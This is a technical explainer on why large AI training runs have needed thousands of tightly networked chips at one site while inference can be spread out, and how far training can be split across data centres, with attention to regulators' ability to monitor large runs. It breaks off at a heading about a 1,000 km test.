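# Centralised AI training, distributed inference, and the monitoring of large training runs

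## What do training and inference ask of the hardware?

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude depend on two kinds of computation. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference runs the trained model to answer a question, write code or carry out a task. A large training run keeps thousands of chips near full power for days to months (Mughees, Li and colleagues, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, 2026), while the load from inference rises and falls with user demand.

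Developers have mostly trained their largest models in single large data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that this makes training an attractive point for government oversight, because such sites are easy to detect and few organisations own them. Once a model is trained, its owner can copy its files to any site with suitable chips. Some laws already single out models whose training exceeded a certain amount of computation. How well that approach works depends on whether large training runs have to stay in large data centres, which in turn depends on how training and inference use chips and networks.

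### Training, step by step

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers is mostly a set of large tables of numbers called parameters, and the chips multiply the numbers that represent the text by these parameters. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a free online book from Hugging Face, divides each training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the layers to get the model's predictions. In the backward pass, they work back from the errors in those predictions to compute the gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change each parameter needs. Finally, they use the gradient to update the parameters, then start on the next batch.

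The amount of arithmetic follows from a short calculation. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. In the forward pass each parameter costs two FLOP per token, one to multiply and one to add. The backward pass costs four, because the chips must work out two things at every layer: how the error depends on that layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's input, which they need for the layer before. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, arrives in this way at the standard rule of thumb:

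training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention adds little computation for short texts but a great deal for very long ones.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the figures needed to apply the formula to one of its current models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 49 billion of them to process each token. Each layer has 384 separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a token passes through only six of them, plus one further block that all tokens share. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, so the training run took roughly 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources used in AI, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's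 Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some fifty times as much.

In a model of this design, the amount of arithmetic depends on the 49 billion active parameters, but the memory required and the size of the gradient depend on all 1.6 trillion. The FLOP count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much data the chips have to exchange.

DeepSeek increased the batch size to a maximum of 94.4 million tokens, so pretraining took at least about 350,000 steps. The steps must run in sequence because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. Hugging Face explains that a very large batch gives an accurate gradient but makes less use of each token, which wastes computation.

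Memory is the other constraint. In a common set-up that Hugging Face describes, training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter and eight for running averages that guide the update. DeepSeek's set-up differs in detail, but at that rate a model with 1.6 trillion parameters needs about 26 terabytes, before counting the intermediate results of the forward pass. A rack of 72 of NVIDIA's current Rubin chips has only 20.7 terabytes of fast memory. Developers therefore divide a model among many chips, which must pass intermediate results to one another throughout every step.

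All of this describes pretraining, the first stage of a training run, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Later stages start from the pretrained parameters and change them further. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist versions of V4 for different fields, using worked examples and reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to learn the specialists' skills. In the usual method of reinforcement learning, as described in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them against each other, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout, and generating one is inference, so a training run can contain a good deal of inference.

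### Inference, token by token

When a user sends a question, the chips run only the forward pass, which takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token. The work has two phases, which How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* treats as almost separate tasks. The first, prefill, processes the prompt. The prompt's tokens are all known in advance, so the chips can process them together and spend their time on arithmetic, much as in training. The second, generation, produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

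Generating text for one user at a time uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity. NVIDIA reports that one rack of its previous-generation chips produces over 150 tokens per second for each user of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At 98 billion FLOP per token, serving one user takes about 15 trillion FLOP per second, less than a thousandth of what a single Rubin chip can do in 8-bit arithmetic. The time goes into reading parameters from memory, so operators serve many users at once and use each read for all of them. How To Scale Your Model calculates that one of Google's chips must handle about 240 requests at once before arithmetic becomes the limit.

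Each conversation also takes up memory, because the chips store intermediate results for all earlier tokens to avoid processing the whole text again for every new one. This store is called the KV cache. For Llama 2 13B, an older and fairly small model, How To Scale Your Model puts the cache at 6.7 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens. The caches for four such conversations take up as much memory as the model. Newer designs shrink the cache considerably, but a conversation must still continue where its cache is stored, unless the operator moves the cache or computes it again.

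Training also tolerates delay better than inference, because only the total number of tokens per second counts in training, whereas somebody is usually waiting for the output of inference. At 150 tokens per second, the chips have less than seven milliseconds for each token, and in that time the chips sharing a model must exchange results at layer after layer. Green, Won and colleagues (2026), researchers mostly at the chip maker AMD, analysed these exchanges in *NUNA* for several public models running on 64 chips. During generation, the exchanges were typically kilobytes in size. For messages that small, the delay before the first bit arrives matters more than the capacity of the link.

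### Replicas

A replica is one complete working copy of a model, on one chip or a group of chips. Training and inference both use replicas, but the groups differ greatly in size and in how much they depend on each other.

In Meta's largest training runs, a replica consists of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip on which most AI runs), according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). Each replica processes its own share of the batch. The replicas then synchronise by combining their gradients, so they all begin the next step with identical parameters. A normal step takes about 20 seconds.

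A replica for inference can be far smaller. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 3.2 terabytes. Twelve Rubin chips can hold that with a little room to spare, and a full rack leaves ample space for conversation data. Replicas that serve different users have no gradients to combine, so an operator who needs more capacity can start another copy in another city without disrupting the first.

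### Four levels of network

Chips exchange data over networks that differ widely in bandwidth (the amount of data a link carries per second) and delay (the time a message takes to arrive). The table gives current figures, with bandwidth counted in one direction.

| Level | What it joins | Bandwidth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links inside a rack | Up to 72 chips | 12 Tb/s per chip | 1–2 µs |
| Cluster fabric | Racks, halls and neighbouring buildings | 1.6 Tb/s per chip | Very roughly 10–60 µs |
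| Dedicated long-distance fibre | Distant sites | 51 Tb/s per pair of fibres, shared by a whole site | 5 µs per km, or 24 ms over 4,800 km |
| Ordinary internet | Anyone | 60 Mb/s upload from a home, 10 Gb/s from a business | About 100 ms |

*Tb/s, Gb/s and Mb/s are trillions, billions and millions of bits per second. A µs is a millionth of a second and an ms a thousandth.*

The figure for rack links comes from NVIDIA's specification of 3 terabytes per second for each Rubin chip, counting both directions. NVIDIA had earlier announced 3.6 terabytes per second. The delay figure comes from Green and colleagues, who put it at about one microsecond for the link and its switch, and up to 0.9 microseconds for crossing the chip.

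Chips in different racks communicate over the fabric. Ordinary data-centre networks carry traffic between users, servers and storage, whereas the chips in a training run tend to transmit all at once, and NVIDIA sells special Ethernet equipment for that pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the bandwidth per chip. Salpekar and colleagues publish delays only as ratios. Compared with a message between two chips in the same rack, a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same zone of the building, 15 times as long to reach another zone and 30 times as long to reach another building. The microseconds in the table apply those ratios to AMD's figure for a rack, so they indicate only the rough scale of the delays.

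Even a conventional training run may occupy a campus. Salpekar and colleagues write that a cluster of more than 100,000 chips "inevitably spans multiple datacenter (DC) buildings", and Meta's network already extends past a single building. Meta keeps each replica inside one zone or one building so that only the exchange of gradients has to cross between zones or buildings.

The figures for fibre and business internet connections come from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, and the figure for home connections comes from its later article on training over the internet. A single pair of fibres carries more than any one chip can send, but if 100,000 chips share it, each gets about half a gigabit per second, some 3,000 times less than the fabric provides. An operator can add bandwidth by laying more fibre, but this doesn't reduce the delay, because light takes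 five microseconds to travel a kilometre through glass.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gradient, for example, is 3.2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it once takes half a second over a pair of dedicated fibres, 43 minutes over a business internet connection and about five days over a home connection. Pretraining had at least 350,000 steps. If every step required one such transfer, the transfers would take 28 years over the business connection and well over 4,000 years over the home connection. Inference at 150 tokens per second sends a user less than a kilobyte of text per second, which any of these networks can carry.

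### Counting chips, and naming the ways to spread them

Data centres contain chips of several makes and generations, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak performance of an H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases the conversion on 8-bit operations per second and counts more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. A Rubin chip counts as nearly nine. The largest data centre that Epoch AI lists, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has roughly 700,000. The unit measures only arithmetic. Two sites with the same count can have very different networks, so one may be able to train a large model while the other can only serve it.

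The terms for training in more than one place are confusing. Engineers used to call training "distributed" when it ran on several chips, but every large model now needs many chips, so the word no longer distinguishes one large training run from another. Kryś and colleagues propose two narrower meanings. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several physically distant pools of chips, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many parties contribute chips and there is no central coordinator. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the internet on chips on different continents. It fits the definition imperfectly, and they concede that no project had yet become fully decentralised. In centralised training, by contrast, one organisation trains a model at one site, as xAI did with Grok 3. They know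 of no example of a fourth arrangement, in which many parties pool their chips at a single site.

Not everyone uses the terms this way. Epoch AI applies "decentralized" to a hypothetical training run across 23 large data centres on a private fibre network, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed. The distinction matters to regulators because a distributed run has one organisation behind it, with contracts, power connections and a legal address, even if its chips are in a dozen places. With a fully decentralised run, there might be nobody for a regulator to contact.

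Which has to happen in one place, training or inference, and how does that help someone monitor large training runs? "One place" can mean a rack, a campus, or a group of sites hundreds of kilometres apart connected by private fibre, and a monitor would look for different things in each case.

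## Why has pretraining needed thousands of chips on one fast network?

DeepSeek-V3, the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is a good example because DeepSeek published nearly all the details of its training. The model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.66 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. A single H800 would have needed about 300 years, but DeepSeek used 2,048 of them and finished in under two months.

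Developers can't compensate for having only a few chips by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months (with a range of six to fourteen) aren't worthwhile, because chips and algorithms improve so fast that a developer would do better to start later. Even over nine months, a training run that used as much compute as Grok 4's would need about 35,000 H100s, assuming that they reach 30% of their peak 8-bit speed.

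That accounts for the number of chips. How fast their network has to be depends on how developers divide the work among them.

### Four ways to divide the work

Developers combine four methods, which differ in what the chips have to send each other.

| Method | What each chip or group works on | What the chips send | How often | Network that can carry it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A share of the batch | Gradients | Once per step | Fabric, including links between buildings |
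| Pipeline parallelism | A block of successive layers | Each token's intermediate results | At each boundary between blocks, forward and backward | Fabric |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | Each token's intermediate results, to its experts and back | In every layer that has experts | Fabric, with help from the links inside a server or rack |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each table of parameters | Partial results | After every one or two multiplications | Links inside a server or rack |

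*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) argues that developers can split a training run only along its batch, its depth, its experts or the width of its layers. It counts splitting one long text among several chips as a form of data parallelism.

**Data parallelism** puts the least load on the network, because replicas exchange only gradients, once per step. But every replica needs the complete model, which for DeepSeek-V3 takes nearly 11 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, so developers use the other three methods to divide the model within each replica.

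**Tensor parallelism** puts the heaviest load on the network. Each chip multiplies by its own slice of a table of weights and gets only part of the answer, and the chips must combine these parts before they can go on. DeepSeek-V3 represents each token as 7,168 numbers between layers and has 61 layers. If groups of eight chips shared every layer, with two exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each chip would send about 6 megabytes for every token. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that developers therefore use the method only over very fast links such as NVLink, which connects NVIDIA chips within a server or rack. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek did not use tensor parallelism because NVIDIA had cut the H800's NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with export rules.

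**Pipeline parallelism** needs much less bandwidth. One group of chips runs the first few layers and passes the results to the group that has the next few. For DeepSeek-V3, that means sending about 14 kilobytes per token across each boundary, and the same again in the backward pass. The difficulty is idle time, since the last group has nothing to do until the first results reach it. Developers reduce the wait by cutting the batch into smaller pieces, called microbatches, and feeding them in one after another. With p groups and m microbatches, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle for this share of the time:

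idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With DeepSeek's 16 groups, 16 microbatches would waste 48% of the time and 64 would waste 19%. Very small microbatches are inefficient too, because the chips must reread the parameters from memory for each one.

The backward pass calculates how the error depends on each layer's input and how it depends on the layer's parameters. The previous group of chips needs only the first result to continue, so better schedules leave the second calculation until the chips would otherwise be idle. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, also feeds microbatches in from both ends of the pipeline.

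**Expert parallelism** applies to models that, like DeepSeek's, send each token through only a few experts. In DeepSeek-V3, 58 of the layers have 256 such experts each, spread over 64 chips in eight servers. In each of these layers, the chips send every token's 7,168 numbers to the eight experts chosen for it and collect the results. DeepSeek found that this traffic would take about as long as the arithmetic, so it limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the cluster's fabric once for each server, at 50 gigabytes per second per chip, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips at 160 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek also ran the transfers during the arithmetic, so they added almost no delay.

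Large training runs combine several methods of dividing the work. The traffic from each method grows with the number of parts it creates, but the number of chips is the product of those numbers, so several modest divisions create less traffic than one extreme division. Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, was trained with 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism on 4,096 chips.

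### What synchronisation costs

Replicas can combine their gradients in a ring exchange. Suppose N replicas form a circle and each cuts its gradient into N pieces. In every round, each replica sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers for that piece and passes on the sum in the next round. After N − 1 rounds, each replica has the finished sum for one piece. The finished pieces then travel around the circle for another N − 1 rounds, until every replica has all of them.

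Each replica has now sent 2(N − 1) pieces, each 1/N of the gradient, and received the same amount. The exchange therefore takes roughly

time ≈ 2 × (N − 1)/N × gradient size / bandwidth + 2 × (N − 1) × delay

Each replica sends 1.75 times the size of the gradient when there are eight replicas, and almost exactly twice the size when there are a thousand. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that chips passing partial sums to each other can't send less than this, although switches that do the adding can roughly halve the traffic.

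The second term grows with the number of replicas. For a ring of 1,000, the delays add up to about 0.1 seconds if each is 60 microseconds, as on a slow path through a fabric, but to more than three minutes if each is 100 milliseconds, as on the ordinary internet. Other patterns of exchange need fewer rounds.

Epoch AI uses DeepSeek-V3 to show how long synchronisation would take over home connections. For most of the training run, each batch had 15,360 texts of about 4,000 tokens, or 63 million tokens, so the run needed about 235,000 updates. At 32 bits per parameter, the gradient is 2.7 terabytes, and each participant has to send twice that for every update. At 60 Mb/s, each update would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. The table repeats the calculation for faster connections.

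| Connection for each replica | Time per update | Time for 235,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Home upload, 60 Mb/s | 8 days | About 5,000 years |
| One link of 400 Gb/s | 107 seconds | Nearly 10 months |
| 8 such links | 13 seconds | 5 weeks |
| 1,024 such links | 0.1 seconds | 7 hours |

These times cover only the exchange of gradients. DeepSeek's cluster processed a trillion tokens every 3.7 days, or about 20 seconds per step. With a single 400 Gb/s link, the chips would compute for 20 seconds and then sit idle for nearly two minutes, unless some of the transfer could happen during the computation.

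Each of DeepSeek's chips had a 400 Gb/s link, and the cluster was fast because it had so many of these links. Each server held eight chips and eight network cards of that speed. A chip needs to exchange gradients only for the parameters it holds, and only with the chips that hold the same parameters in other replicas. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips and the layers over 16 groups, so a full set of experts occupied 1,024 chips. The last row of the table is therefore a fair approximation of a real cluster. Dedicated fibre between two sites can also carry many such links side by side.

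Developers can shrink the gradient as well. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, for its newer model, DeepSeek halved the traffic by rounding the experts' gradients to 16 bits before sending them. Repeated adding at such low precision would build up errors, so DeepSeek replaced the ring with an exchange in which the chips first send each other the rounded numbers directly, and each chip then adds up its share at 32 bits. Methods such as DiLoCo go further and synchronise only once every few hundred steps.

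### Why the number of steps can't simply be cut

If DeepSeek had used batches a hundred times as large, it would have needed only 2,350 updates, and slow links would have seemed less impractical. Larger batches also give the chips more microbatches to work on. But the critical batch size limits the benefit of larger batches. Up to this size, the model makes roughly the same progress per token, so doubling the batch halves the number of steps. Beyond it, the model learns less from each token.

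In 2018 McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for this trade-off, which Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, states as

(K/K_min − 1) × (D/D_min − 1) = 1

Here K is the number of steps and D the number of tokens that a model needs to reach a given quality. K_min is the number of steps it would need with an enormous batch, and D_min the number of tokens it would need with a tiny one. The critical batch size is D_min/K_min, and training at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. To get within 10% of the minimum number of steps, a developer would have to train on 11 times the minimum number of tokens, with a proportional increase in computation.

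Schaipp points out a flaw in the formula. It implies that the smallest possible batch is always the most efficient, but in experiments with AdamW, the usual method of turning gradients into updates, the best batch size grows with the amount of data. Schaipp instead models the error of the finished model as a sum of separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps. When fitted to the results of earlier training runs, this model gives a best batch size proportional to the number of tokens to the power of 0.57. The number of steps is then proportional to the number of tokens to the power of 0.43, so a training run on ten times as much data needs about 2.7 times as many steps.

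Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took saved versions of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from different points in training. They started several short training runs from each version, using different batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did no noticeable harm after 2 billion tokens. The critical size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 17 million tokens, with a similar pattern in both models. Developers can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them during training. Merrill and colleagues used this method to train the smaller model in 43% fewer steps, with a slightly better result.

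DeepSeek used a batch of 63 million tokens, well above what the published rules suggest. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a rule from Zhang and colleagues, in which the critical batch size is 22.91 times the number of training tokens to the power of 0.47. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that is about 35 million, and Epoch AI's version of the rule, which has a smaller constant, gives 27 million. Extrapolating from small models to one this size is risky, and DeepSeek-V3 also has experts. Khona, Vavre and colleagues point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) that if each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, each expert receives only about 3% of the batch on average. Most of the parameters are therefore still trained on fairly small batches, and only the parts that every token passes through receive the full batch.

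Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA also tested two newer alternatives to AdamW, Muon and SOAP. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while the newer methods account for how the parameters in a table relate to one another. On models with up to 72 billion parameters, both maintained quality with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. DeepSeek has used Muon at a larger scale, to train V4. With V3's batch size, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have needed about 525,000 steps for its 33 trillion tokens. Its larger batch cut that to roughly 350,000, which is a useful reduction but far too small to make a home connection practical.

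### Waiting for the slowest chip

No replica can start the next step until it has the combined gradient, and within a replica the chips wait for each other at every exchange between layers. One slow chip can therefore hold up tens of thousands of others. Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta's engineers find the slow chip by measuring how long each chip spends in these exchanges. The slow chip spends the least time because it arrives last, when the others are already waiting. Because all the chips compute and wait together, the whole site's power draw rises and falls with each step.

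A broken chip is worse than a slow one, because in ordinary synchronous training a single failure stops the whole run and every chip has to go back to the last saved state. Meta recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training run on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware faults caused 78% of them, most often in the chips' memory, and server maintenance caused about 6%. At that scale, the interruptions took up only 3% to 5% of the training time.

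The losses grow quickly with the number of chips, because failures become more frequent and each restart takes longer. For 100,000 GPUs, Meta puts the interval between failures at 18 minutes and the restart at up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Reconnecting the chips takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. Finding replacements for failed chips can take another five minutes, unless the operator keeps spares ready. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), by engineers at TikTok's owner, also describes frequent failures, including jobs that hang without an error message.

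Some faults are hard to find even when all the equipment is in one place. Meta traced 37 interruptions to seven servers that were producing wrong numbers, and some of the investigations took several days. In one case, 32 parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values.

All this favours a single site. Spare chips can serve any part of the training run if they are on the same fast network, and the same technicians can replace any server. A repaired replica also needs a fresh copy of the model and its running averages. Meta's system fetches that copy from other GPUs within tens of seconds. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 16 bytes per parameter, transferring it over a 10 Gb/s business connection would take nearly six hours.

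Meta's solution, however, weakens the argument. Its newer system takes only the affected replica offline while the others keep training. When the replica returns, it loads the latest state during a step and contributes a gradient of zeros at the end of that step. The normal exchange then gives it the same parameters as the others. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent productively from 44% to 80%. Experiments on 256 GPUs found no significant harm to the model. A training run that can continue after losing a replica in one building could also continue after losing one at another site.

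*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different remedy, which is to give several groups of chips the same pieces of data so that other groups can cover for a failed server. This takes two to three times as much computation. The evidence comes from simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, in which the method took 40% to 50% less time than ordinary replication.

### How large can a synchronised training run get?

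In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how far developers could scale up training before the movement of data limited them. They assumed a training run lasts three months, ignored failures, and modelled clusters of H100s in servers of eight, with NVLink inside each server and InfiniBand, a type of fabric, between them. For a model without separate experts, they estimated that beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the chips would fall below 80% of the speed a single chip can sustain. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a training run could not finish in three months with any number of chips.

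The lower limit comes from bandwidth. Spreading a training run over more chips gives each one smaller tables to multiply. Multiplying two square tables with d rows takes about 2d³ FLOP and requires the chip to move about 3d² numbers, so halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. At some point, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. Developers can add more chips past this limit, but the chips then spend more and more of their time waiting for data.

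The upper limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall, comes from delay. Epoch AI derives it by comparing the shortest possible step with the time available for each step:

4 × layers × delay ≤ training time × batch size / (20 × parameters)

The 4 stands for two multiplications per layer in each direction. The 20 comes from a rule of thumb that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. With 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds for each multiplication and exchange, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so about 1.8 billion steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per step, that is enough to train a model with nearly 400 trillion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

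Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that their results are accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude, because small changes in the assumptions have large effects. At the time, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it expected developers to reach the lower limit in around three years. Epoch AI's current estimate for Grok 4 is still about 40 times below that limit.

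Hardware has since changed in two opposing ways. NVLink now joins 72 chips in a rack instead of eight in a server, which gives developers far more room for tensor and expert parallelism. The 2024 simulations suggest this could matter a great deal. With NVLink speeds between all chips, the lower limit rose to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and with a tenfold cut in delays as well, it rose to 5 × 10³¹. But arithmetic speed has grown faster than link speed. A Rubin chip does nearly nine times as many operations per second as an H100, but it has only three to four times the NVLink bandwidth and, compared with DeepSeek's cluster, four times the fabric bandwidth. The step from the A100 to the H100 was similarly unbalanced, and it lowered the limit slightly in the simulations.

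Batch size matters more, and the 2024 assumptions about it now look cautious. Epoch AI found that using the rule from Zhang and colleagues would raise the lower limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. DeepSeek's batches of 94.4 million tokens are 24 times as large as those in the latency calculation. The latency wall rises with the square of the batch size, but for mixture-of-experts models it falls in proportion to the ratio of total to active parameters, which is about 33 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With the same delay and number of layers, the wall would therefore rise about 17-fold, to roughly 3 × 10³² FLOP.

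## Can one run be spread across several large data centres?

A developer who has to divide a training run between sites can put whole replicas of the model at each one, so that only gradients travel between sites. The training method stays the same, so distance affects how long each step takes but not what the model learns.

### A 10-gigawatt training run on 23 sites

Epoch AI worked out what it would take to spread a 10-gigawatt training run across several data centres. That is more power than the largest power station in the United States can produce. It chose 23 gas-fired power stations in the eastern half of the country that stand idle for much of the year, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. In its hypothetical design, each station has a data centre beside it, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre connects the data centres.

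The sites would hold about 51,000 racks of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, or 3.7 million GPUs. Running at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed for 100 days, they would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the amount used to train Grok 4. That is enough to pretrain a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. A real developer would use much of this computation for reinforcement learning and generating training data, which are easier to divide between sites. Epoch AI modelled only pretraining because it is the hardest case.

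With a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, the run takes 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI allows about 5% of each step, or 250 milliseconds, for synchronisation. Even if every chip sat idle during synchronisation, the run would last 105 days instead of 100.

Signal delay takes up little of this allowance. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through fibre, and the switches add only 28 microseconds per site. Sending the data takes most of the time. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 1.15 petabits (1,150 trillion bits). The sites pass it round the ring in both directions at once, so each link carries about one gradient's worth of data each way. At 6 petabits per second, that takes about 190 milliseconds, for a total of about 220 milliseconds.

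Carrying six petabits per second over land takes only 120 pairs of fibres, although that is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. Laying a cable costs about $53,000 per km, and the fibre and its casing add $6,700. Including about 240 switches at each site, the network costs about $410 million. The buildings would cost around $90 billion and the racks $150 billion, so the network adds less than 0.2% to their combined cost.

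The estimate leaves out optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. At 800 Gb/s per channel, the ring would need about 345,000 of them. If each cost $10,000, they would add $3.5 billion, which is far more than the cost of the rest of the network but only 1.4% of the cost of the buildings and racks.

### What the result depends on

The size of the model hardly matters. A larger model has a larger gradient, but it also takes longer to process each batch, and the two effects cancel out. Leaving delay aside,

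synchronisation time / computing time ≈ (16 × total parameters / bandwidth) ÷ (6 × active parameters × batch size / computing speed)

where bandwidth is in bits per second and computing speed is the FLOP per second that all the chips together achieve. The result therefore depends on the ratio of total to active parameters, the batch size, the bandwidth and the speed of the chips. The table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column gives the extra training time if the chips do nothing during the exchange.

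| Assumption | Time per step | Synchronisation | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's design | 4.8 s | 0.22 s | 4.5% |
| Twice the delay | 4.8 s | 0.24 s | 5% |
| 33 total parameters per active one, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, instead of 18 | 4.8 s | 0.37 s | 8% |
| Links of 400 Tb/s | 4.8 s | 2.9 s | 61% |
| Batch of 360 million tokens | 1.5 s | 0.22 s | 14% |
| Batch of 94.4 million tokens, as for DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.41 s | 0.22 s | 53% |

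Bandwidth is easy to buy, because most of the cost of the fibre is in laying the cable. The assumption about batch size is weaker. Epoch AI got its figure of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating a published rule for the critical batch size to a dataset 60 times as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The rule from Zhang and colleagues gives only about 360 million. With that smaller batch, the developer could still keep the extra time to 5%, but would need about 22 petabits per second, which would roughly double Epoch AI's figure for the cost of the network.

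With DeepSeek's actual batch size, no amount of bandwidth would keep the exchange within five per cent of a step, because that is 20 milliseconds and light takes 24 milliseconds to get round the ring. The developer would have to overlap the exchange with computation, which is possible because the gradients for the last layers are ready while the chips are still working back through the earlier ones. Epoch AI's estimate does not allow for this overlap, so it is too pessimistic in this respect.

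Epoch AI's analysis is optimistic in other respects. It assumes that each site already works smoothly on its own. Meta's engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, and at the same rate a cluster of 3.7 million would have one about every 30 seconds. A single campus of that size would have the same problem. Whether the sites could get enough power is also doubtful. The power station with the most spare capacity produces only 2% of what it could over a year, but it runs when the local grid most needs it. Epoch AI concedes that these particular stations probably couldn't provide so much capacity.

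### The runs that Google has completed

Google has trained frontier models across more than one data centre since 2023. For Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, it combined groups of 4,096 of its own AI chips (TPUs) from several data centres. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google split the model across the chips in each group and the data across the groups. Its networks were fast enough for ordinary synchronous training.

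Google trained Gemini 2.5 in much the same way, on several groups of 8,960 newer chips each, in multiple data centres. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) reports that the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives 97% on a similar measure for Gemini 1.0, which used fewer chips.

Distance doesn't seem to explain the difference. Hardware failures interrupted the later run several times an hour. About half of the lost time went into dropping the failed chips and continuing with the rest, which took tens of seconds each time. The other half went into rare cases where this didn't work. But neither percentage separately measures how much the links between data centres slow training, because the time that exchanging data adds to each step might not count as lost time.

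Google hasn't published how far apart the data centres were. *Multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, quotes Google's Thomas Kurian as saying that Gemini was "trained across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 needed only about 40 megawatts of power and two to four buildings close together, perhaps all on one campus in New Albany, Ohio. These runs therefore prove that developers can train a frontier model across several data centres, but not that the data centres can be a thousand kilometres apart.

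Google's sites suit this approach. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, describes groups of Google campuses around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio. According to Epoch AI, the three campuses at Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs had about 380,000 H100-equivalents in total in June 2026, though no single campus had more than 160,000.

OpenAI has completed such a run too, for GPT-4.5. *Multicluster training* also quotes an OpenAI paper on power supply that describes large jobs occupying most of a data centre "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid".

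### A test over 1,000 km

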